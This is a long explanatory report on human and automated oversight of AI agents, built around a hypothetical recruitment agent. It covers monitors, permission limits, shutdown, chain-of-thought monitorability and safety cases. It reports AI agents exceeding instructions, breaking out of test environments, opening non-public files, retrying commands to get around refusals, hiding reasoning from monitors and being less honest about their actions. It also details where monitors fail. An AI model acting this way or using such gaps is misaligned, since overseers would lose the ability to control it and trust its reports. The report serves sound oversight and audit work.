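An explanation can show a recruiter why the agent gave a low score, but it can also make a wrong score more convincing. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the participants who had AI support saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade and still followed the discriminatory system. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

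Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. The linked summary in Hossain and colleagues' experiment named an action's likely effect and let reviewers open the events behind it, but did not tell them whether the action was a violation. A busy recruiter may simply believe the recruitment agent when it reports "no retail experience found", but if the screen also shows the employment section of the CV, she can see the candidate's five years in the family shop.

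*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum et al., 2024) finds that training and confidence scores have inconsistent benefits, although it also mentions cases in which operators caught a system's errors. General warnings about bias are probably the weakest form of training, since the warning in the hiring experiment achieved so little.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The problem is inherent in recruitment, because nobody finds out how well a wrongly rejected applicant would have done the job. Practice cases with known errors can provide the missing feedback.

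People can also lose skills they have already learned. If recruiters only confirm or correct the agent's rankings, they get less practice in judging applications on their own. Gaube and colleagues call this a dilemma because using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. The chain could have each recruiter rank the applicants for a few vacancies a month without the agent, which would also prepare them for days when it is switched off.

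### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that they are mistaken to rely on people to correct algorithms, because results like these suggest that people mostly cannot do so.

Green considers such rules harmful in some cases, because they create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems that nobody should use. An agency that could not defend an unreliable algorithm on its merits can point to the official who signs each decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

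He wants to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to the retail chain. If one in five of the agent's proposed rejections is wrong, a recruiter who catches 60% of these mistakes misses the other 40%, which is 8% of all proposed rejections. Her review reduces the harm, but it could also help the software company sell a product that is not good enough.

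Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to keep overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is the right duty, or that authorities can enforce it, because awareness is a state of mind. They also criticise the focus on providers, since the bias depends on both the system's design and the conditions of use, such as workload, many of which the deployer controls. They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people interact with AI.

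The hiring experiments support their doubts about awareness. Participants who knew that a system was discriminatory still made discriminatory choices with it.

### When oversight can work

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but see it as a reason to organise oversight better. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Laux and colleagues, grew out of a 2025 seminar. It cites Green's warning that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and it defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Its framework sets out preconditions for monitoring and intervening, which for the retail chain come down to four questions.

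To catch a mistake, the recruiter needs information about it that she can see, notice and interpret correctly. A warning that appears on a different screen after she has made her decision does not meet this requirement.

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result herself, the skill to judge the application, and a clear rule about who acts. When researchers applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that two people formally shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other.

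A reviewer must be able to act before the harm occurs, and with reasonable effort. Under the framework, interventions are less feasible when they are frequent or laborious, which fits the experience of users who switched off their approval prompts.

A reviewer needs a reason to look for mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The professionals in the hiring experiment put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so what the chain's managers praise may matter more than its written policy.

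The framework also divides the work between several layers. A recruiter corrects individual decisions in real time, developers look at patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's critique, because one recruiter is no longer expected to notice discrimination that only appears across hundreds of cases.

Nobody has yet shown that companies that meet all these conditions catch more errors. The researchers tested the framework as a template for documenting oversight in four fields and report that it exposed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure detection rates. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. Their position here is close to Green's, because a company that cannot meet the conditions has to restrict the system beforehand or not use it.

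### What a standard can fix in advance

The experiments are most useful for writing a standard when the weaknesses they found are likely to appear in many workplaces. The standard could require the interface to show reviewers the original instruction, the exact action and the evidence behind it, with a link to the source. It could also set rules for authority, such as requiring a named reviewer who can override a decision without asking a manager. It could require training to include practice with realistic errors and feedback on each answer.

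Workload is harder to standardize because a safe number of cases per hour depends on the task. A standard could still require every company to set a limit, justify it with test results and stop sending reviewers new cases once they reach it. Langer and colleagues point out that almost any form of oversight could count as compliant without concrete standards, and that a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

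No standard can state in advance how many errors a particular group of recruiters will catch. Two chains that use the same agent, screens and training course will probably have different detection rates if one hires for a few similar shop jobs and the other for fifty occupations. Each chain therefore has to measure H and F with its own staff and its normal caseload. It should keep errors as rare in the test as they are in practice, because people who expect a mistake in every second case will look harder than they do in their normal work.

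The result also goes out of date. Recruiters get used to the agent, and a new language model may make fewer mistakes but of a kind the recruiters have never seen. The chain should repeat the measurement after every major update, and at regular intervals even if the software stays the same.

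## How well automated monitoring and stopping work

Even a well-trained recruiter cannot review thousands of agent actions an hour. Companies therefore use software to limit, check, delay or stop an agent's actions, and involve a person in only some of them. Most of the performance figures below come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. The recruitment agent takes comparable actions when it reads a database, changes records and sends messages, but its figures may differ.

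### Permission limits outside the model

A separate program enforces permission limits, such as the recruitment agent's ban on deleting applications. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the program receives the agent's account, the tool and the details of the request, then allows or refuses the request. Its decision is the same whether the language model misread its instructions or followed a hidden one in a CV.

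Article 14 lets a provider build oversight measures into a system, including permission limits. Nannini and colleagues also derive permission limits from the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, and argue that any standard based on this requirement has to address access rights in the design of systems that use tools. They report that the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. An agent that can run any program it writes can do almost anything its account allows, so removing a few of its tools does little to limit it.

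Instructions to a model are less reliable than an enforced limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models did deliberately difficult office tasks, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the share of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases. A payment system that refuses every transaction without a recorded approval would have blocked them.

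In ordinary use, permission limits fail mostly because people set them too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad. The retail chain could make this mistake by giving the agent full database access during a busy week and forgetting to withdraw it.

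Limits on which actions an agent can take also don't ensure that a permitted action is sensible. An agent allowed to send the approved rejection letter can still send it to the best candidate.

### Automated checks of each action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a second language model replaces the human who approves an agent's actions before they take effect. The agent can read files, and edit files within the user's project, without this check. Before other actions, such as running a command or sending data out, the second model receives the user's messages, the agent's actions so far, and rules on trusted systems and forbidden actions. It then allows or refuses the action. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

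The engineers withhold the agent's explanations from the second model, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a harmful action. They also withhold the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions.

The check has two stages. The first quickly allows or flags each action, and errs towards flagging. The second reasons at length about the flagged actions only. Anthropic's engineers tested the check on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted.

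| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. It may also be too low, since the engineers could include only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

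In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The same could happen with the recruitment agent if a manager writes "clear out the old applications" and the agent starts deleting applications for jobs that are still open. The check would detect the deletion but might accept the manager's message as permission, so a permission limit is safer for actions like this.

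Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. The recruitment agent might read applicants' dates of birth, write notes about their "likely length of service" and, a week later, sort candidates by those notes. Each step looks acceptable, but together they may amount to age discrimination.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, its new safeguards caught "considerably more" of them, and the company judged the rest to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, so a buyer cannot compare this monitor with Anthropic's check.

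Automated checks, like permission limits, are measures a provider can build in under Article 14. They also help a deployer monitor the system under Article 26.

### Alerts and the cost of false alarms

An alert is a message to a named person about a measurement or a flagged action. Alerts help overseers notice anomalies, one of the abilities listed in Article 14(4), but they often fail because people receive too many false alarms.

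As an illustration, suppose the software company monitors its recruitment agent for all its customers at once. The agent takes 50,000 actions a day, and 50 of them are harmful, such as sending an applicant's file to the wrong employer. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers spend three minutes on each alert and recognise 60% of the flagged harms, about the rate in one of the experiments on human review.

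- Harmful actions flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- Harmless actions flagged: 49,950 × 0.02 = 999
- Alerts: 45 + 999 = 1,044, of which about 4% are right
- Review time: 1,044 × 3 minutes = about 52 hours
- Harmful actions stopped: 45 × 0.60 = 27

The monitor misses 5 of the 50 harmful actions and the reviewers miss another 18. The company needs 11 reviewers for this if nobody reviews for more than five hours a day.

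The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row on faster review, which also assumes that hurried reviewers recognise fewer harms.

| Assumption changed | Alerts a day | Share that are right | Hours of review | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,044 | 4% | 52 | 27 of 50 |
| Monitor flags 99% of harmful actions | 1,049 | 5% | 52 | 30 of 50 |
| Monitor flags 50% of harmful actions | 1,024 | 2% | 51 | 15 of 50 |
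| Monitor flags 5% of harmless actions | 2,543 | 2% | 127 | 27 of 50 |
| Monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions | 245 | 18% | 12 | 27 of 50 |
| Reviewers recognise 80% of flagged harms | 1,044 | 4% | 52 | 36 of 50 |
| Reviewers take one minute and recognise 40% | 1,044 | 4% | 17 | 18 of 50 |
| Only 5 actions a day are harmful | 1,004 | 0.4% | 50 | 3 of 5 |

The false alarm rate determines almost the entire review workload. If it falls from 2% to 0.4%, the company saves 40 hours a day. By this calculation the company stops no more harm than before, but in practice reviewers would probably catch more, because about one alert in five would be correct instead of one in 23, and people tend to miss rare errors.

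Sellers are likely to advertise the detection rate, but raising it from 90% to 99% stops only three more harmful actions, because reviewers still overlook 40% of those the monitor flags. Training reviewers better could achieve more. In the last row, a safer agent hardly reduces the reviewers' workload, because nearly all alerts concern harmless actions.

The company could instead let the software block every flagged action without human approval. With the original rates, this would block 45 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. With the rates Anthropic measured for both stages of its check, it would block about 42 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. A blocked coding agent can usually try another way, so its developer can tolerate some false alarms. In recruitment, an applicant could lose the chance of a job if an interview invitation were wrongly blocked, so someone would still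 have to review the blocked actions the same day.

### Holding queues

All these calculations assume that the agent cannot carry out a flagged action until a reviewer has checked it. If the agent acts before the reviewer reads the alert, the reviewers still find 27 harmful actions a day but stop none of them.

A holding queue, like the one for rejection emails, keeps a proposed action until someone releases, changes or cancels it, which gives overseers time for the override that Article 14 requires. Since a company cannot hold everything, Paul and Nandy sort actions into three groups. The agent has to wait for approval before an irreversible action. It may carry out a reversible action of moderate risk at once, but a person reviews the action within a set time. People check only a sample of the remaining actions. The recruitment agent's rejection emails would belong in the first group, its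 rankings in the second and its interview reminders in the third.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. If 50 of a day's 50,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 400 would contain at least one harmful action on only about one day in three, while 400 of the monitor's alerts would contain about 17 harmful actions. The company should still take a small random sample, because it can reveal types of harm that the monitor never flags.

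Companies may also put an action in the wrong group, for example by treating a public post as reversible because it can be deleted. OpenAI told a research model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the model also published them on GitHub, a public software platform. The company closed the GitHub entry quickly, but other participants in the same programming contest had already seen the method, and they used it in their own entries. Closing the entry could not undo the disclosure.

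In ordinary use, queues also fill up. If four reviewers can handle 400 of the 1,044 alerts a day, more than 3,200 actions will be waiting after five days, and a manager will be tempted to release them all at once. Similarly, 62% of Anthropic's users had at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Reviewing a plan may be a better use of people's time than approving single actions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it does not measure how well they catch danger, because some may just prefer a different approach. For a driving job, the recruitment agent could ask a recruiter to approve the rule "reject applicants without a driving licence" before applying it to 200 people.

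### Shutdown

A shutdown function brings the agent to a safe state on a command from a person or a signal from a monitor. It helps meet the stop requirement in Article 14 and the deployer's duty under Article 26 to suspend a risky system.

Anthropic's coding agent automatically stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session. If nobody is connected, the program ends. Counting refusals is sensible because an agent may keep trying after it is refused. In a test described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did.

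A company that copies this rule should adjust the numbers to the length of its sessions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions will receive about four mistaken refusals and will almost never reach the limit of 20. An agent that takes 5,000 will receive about 20, so it will stop needlessly roughly half the time. These estimates assume that false alarms are independent. For an agent that runs for weeks, a limit per 1,000 actions would work better than one per session.

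Shutdown often fails because it stops only part of the system. An agent may have started other agents, scheduled a task for the night or passed messages to another program. The manager can press the stop button and see on the screen that the agent has stopped, yet the scheduled task still sends 300 emails at 2 a.m. The software company therefore has to give the stop function a list of everything the agent can start, and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

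A stop can also come too late. Anthropic reports that its agent once tried to end processes on roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and to delete jobs that were training models. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Even a person who pressed a stop button within a minute might not have saved the jobs.

### Published performance figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures comparing its automated check with human approval. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. The testers caught only six commands that the check had allowed, so using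 both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but weaker evidence that the check is good enough. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's ordinary mistakes often look reasonable. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a check that refused every command would have scored 100%.

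Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the check caused it, because users chose their own mode and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

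Two outside companies tested the check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so an update can cause new misses even when it improves the average.

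Trajectory Labs tried to take over the agent with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check switched on. This is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest models succeeded without it. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 253 actions with a less favourable result. The tasks included deleting old branches of a software project and cancelling jobs, and the instructions varied in how specific they were. The check missed 81.0% of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked about a fifth of each, and in this test did not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. This was partly because 93 of the actions never reached the second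 model. The exact figures deserve caution because a language model labelled the actions, with some human verification, and BestHub's account is second-hand.

The same product caught 89%, 83% or 19% of harmful actions, depending on the test. The tests differed in how obvious the danger was and how clearly the user had stated what the agent was allowed to do. The retail chain should ask for detection and false alarm rates measured on recruitment actions, using instructions like those its managers write.

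Customer reports do not fill this gap. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but if most of the refusals were false alarms, the figure would mainly show that the check wastes time.

### Detection and notification in the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal model research public spending on medicine as part of a test. The model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the Australian government agency Services Australia, and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

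The harm appears to have been limited, but the response was slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, from which the delays can be reconstructed.

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
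| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

Detection took longest. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it had records of what the agent did, but no alert appears to have led anyone to look at them in June. By the time anyone examined them eight weeks later, the records could help explain the breach but not stop it.

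OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. A company needs to check whether an incident happened, but it can send a short warning first and add details later, as the AI Act allows providers to do for serious incidents. The Act's 15-day limit would probably not have applied to this internal test, but it shows what European legislators consider a reasonable time for reporting.

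The email then went to a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to the Australian prime minister that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". The government was also slow to pass on the news, and its AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

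The software company can avoid much of this delay by agreeing with each customer on a named contact, a telephone number and a deadline that starts when someone first suspects an incident. It should set a separate deadline for telling the public. Tom's Hardware describes an OpenAI framework under which cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track" before publication. Security may justify delaying publication, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help attackers, but it does not justify a delay in telling the affected organisation.

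In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running without the safeguards that protected OpenAI's released products at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and believes they would have prevented the incident. According to Information Age, the Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

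OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including internal use, and the monitoring sends alerts to people who can stop the work. It paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. The retail chain could leave a similar gap if it connected a trial version of the recruitment agent to its real applicant database and planned to switch on the monitor only at launch.

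### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text and flag signs of trouble. If the recruitment agent writes "aged 58, unlikely to stay long" before it proposes rejecting a candidate, the monitor can detect a reason that the score alone would not reveal.

Chains of thought are becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Capable models may also behave differently when monitored.

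OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other evaluations Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But according to the system card, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, some of the decline may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also did much better than Sol on the office tasks, which are better evidence because they measured outcomes. The improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how large it is from the flags alone.

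The trend may continue. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can process information repeatedly through the same layers without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The software company would benefit from such a standard because it buys its language model and cannot control how the model reasons.

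Until one exists, the software company should treat written reasoning as a lead. A suspicious sentence justifies a closer look at the application, but an innocent-looking one does not show that the rejection was fair. Compliance evidence should rest on what the agent did, such as the records it opened, the emails it sent and the candidates it rejected. Anthropic's check already excludes the agent's explanations, so it would keep its main source of information if a new model wrote less.

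## How a protocol is tested and audited

Records of an agent's actions and its reviewers' decisions become useful evidence once someone uses them to test a claim, such as the claim that the retail chain's recruiters can stop wrong rejections. The chain can test this claim with a checklist, an experiment or both. It also has to decide who runs the test, because an authority will probably trust an outsider's result more than the chain's own.

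### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns each requirement of Article 14 into an item for an auditor to tick. In examples from Langer and colleagues, the auditor confirms that the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor could go through twenty such items with the chain's HR manager in a morning. But the chain would get the same result whether its recruiters catch 80% of the agent's mistakes or 20%. Adding items, such as the skills overseers need or the longest shift they may work, helps only a little, and the list could grow indefinitely.

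An experiment measures oversight directly. People oversee the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should, and replace wrong decisions with right ones. The last of these is easy to forget, but a recruiter may sense that something is wrong with a shortlist and still add the wrong candidate.

Experiments are expensive because they need people who know how to run user studies, and often several studies to reach a reliable conclusion. Results from one job also transfer poorly to another. Langer and colleagues point out that people who oversee self-driving cars may have to stay alert for long periods, while those who oversee hiring software may need training in moral reasoning.

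Before the test, the chain has to decide what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels: people can take over when the AI fails, they can detect its errors while it is running, or they can achieve better results with the AI than either would alone. The chain's recruiters might easily rank applicants by hand when the agent is off but still miss most of its mistakes when it is on.

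Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. Definitions of fairness conflict, so two experts may disagree about whether a ranking is fair. The chain can avoid the dispute by planting only clear errors, such as rejecting an applicant who meets every job requirement. The test then measures only how well recruiters catch clear errors, and their detection rate for subtle ones is probably lower.

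Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. This saves money because a recruiter who has no authority to change a ranking fails the checklist, so the chain doesn't need to test whether she notices errors. But a checklist can never clearly show whether recruiters notice errors. A high-risk system would therefore need the experiment almost every time, and the chain would use the checklist mainly to decide when it is ready to run it.

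### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the software company wants to show that its access limits stop the agent from deleting applications. It makes *n* independent attempts to delete one, and the limits block them all. This does not prove that the miss rate, *p*, is zero. The company can only rule out miss rates that would make such a clean result unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

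If the limits miss nothing in 300 trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss at most about 1% of attempts. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the bound noticeably.

| Misses | Upper bound after 300 trials | Upper bound after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

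Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how many harmful actions the agent attempts. If it attempts 50 a day, a control that misses 1% of them lets one through every two days. At 0.1%, one gets through every 20 days.

Only harmful cases count as trials. Correctly letting 10,000 harmless actions pass shows that a monitor has a low false alarm rate, but not how often it misses harmful ones. Tests of human reviewers are therefore slow, because errors should be as rare in the test as in normal work. If 5% of the agent's proposed rejections are wrong, recruiters have to review 6,000 cases to find 300 wrong ones. At three minutes per case, that takes 300 hours, or 15 working days for the chain's four recruiters. If the software company improves the agent so that only 1% are wrong, the same test takes 75 days.

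Human reviewers will almost certainly miss some errors, so the chain should report their detection rate as a range. If recruiters find 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A recruiter who finds nine of ten could have a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. An exercise with ten planted errors is therefore too small to certify a recruiter, though it is useful for training.

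A company can also undermine the calculation by repeating the test until it passes. A control that misses 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of missing none in 300 trials. If the company runs that test 14 times, the chance that at least one run has no misses is about 50%. An auditor should therefore ask for every test the company ran, including the ones it abandoned.

### When a good result stops counting

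The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which the control will be used. Suppose the software company writes ten attacks and makes 30 small variations of each, for a total of 300 trials. If all variations of an attack succeed or fail together, the 300 trials are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the upper bound is 26%.

Attackers violate the second assumption because they don't choose attacks at random. Someone who finds a hidden instruction that works will put it in every CV. Even if the assumption held, the bound could be too loose to be useful. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Anthropic's coding agent give an upper bound of about 0.4%, but attacks on the latest models succeeded less often than that even without the automated check.

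A protocol's test results may not hold after its language model is updated, because a newer model can behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in alignment tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A company that had tested its approval prompts with GPT-6 Astra could not have assumed the same result for the update.

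The people and the task change too, for instance when the chain starts hiring for warehouses as well as shops. Langer and colleagues treat how often to test as an open question. Tests at fixed intervals are easy to plan, but the chain should also agree with the software company on events that trigger a new test.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New language model, or new instructions for it | The agent's error rate, the monitor and the recruiters' detection rate |
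| New tool or wider access rights | Permission limits and the stop function |
| New kinds of job, or applications in another language | Error rate and detection rate for those applications |
| More cases per recruiter than in the test, or many new recruiters | Detection rate |
| Incident, near miss or unfamiliar type of error | The control that failed, with new cases of that type |
| A year without any of these | A smaller version of the whole test |

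OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a similar trigger for the most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist acknowledges that such values are hard to compare between laboratories. A trigger that both sides can see, such as a version number, works better.

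### Assurance cases

An assurance case explains why a system is acceptable, which test results alone cannot do. It is a structured argument that leads from evidence, through smaller claims, to a main claim about one system in one setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and stresses that the argument has to be defensible for a given context.

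For the retail chain, the main claim might be that the agent's rejections do not treat applicants for shop jobs unacceptably, as long as each recruiter reviews no more than 90 cases a day. The chain could support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection goes out before a recruiter has decided | 3,000 failed attempts to get round the queue, and a nightly comparison of emails with decisions | Software company |
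| Recruiters catch at least half of the wrong rejections | 60 of 100 planted errors found at the normal caseload | Retail chain |
| The wrong rejections that remain are few enough to accept | The error rates of the agent and the recruiters, with written reasons | Both |
| Someone will notice if a claim stops being true | Alerts, weekly test applications and the list of triggers | Both |

The third claim is the hardest to support. If 90 of a week's proposed rejections are wrong and recruiters catch 60% of them, 36 still go through. The chain has to justify accepting that number, which a checklist would not require, and it may find that it cannot write down a convincing reason. If so, the case fails even though every control performed as expected, and the chain has to improve the agent or stop using it for rejections.

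A standardised protocol could supply much of the first and last rows, because queues and alerts are tested the same way for every customer. It could also supply the test procedure for the second row, but the chain has to run the test with its own recruiters. For the third row, it can supply little more than a requirement to give reasons.

The evidence format developed by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues would help an auditor follow such an argument. For each test, it records the risk behind the test, the measure meant to reduce that risk, and the company's objective and policy. In one of their examples, a fairness test gives a ratio of 0.65 when the minimum is 0.80. The auditor can trace the result to the risk of gender discrimination in credit approval, and the threshold to an official US guideline. Another field records any consultation with affected people. An empty field would be easy to notice,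 but it would still take a person to recognise a bad reason for a threshold.

Assurance cases can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that writes a case for its own product is tempted to make the same assumption, and it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

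### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that developers will struggle to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

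The guidelines address the Nimrod problem well. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, says that a second member of staff looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, all affected runs are paused under a plan prepared in advance.

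The retail chain could adopt the practice of a dissenting report with little effort. Someone outside the HR department would spend two days trying to show that the agent still rejects good applicants, and the HR manager would answer in writing.

The guidelines cover only training and leave out the deployment of models inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. These are OpenAI's own accounts of its procedures.

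Outsiders have started to examine some of the claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together, these claims form most of an assurance case.

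Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for removals to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

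### Internal auditors and notified bodies

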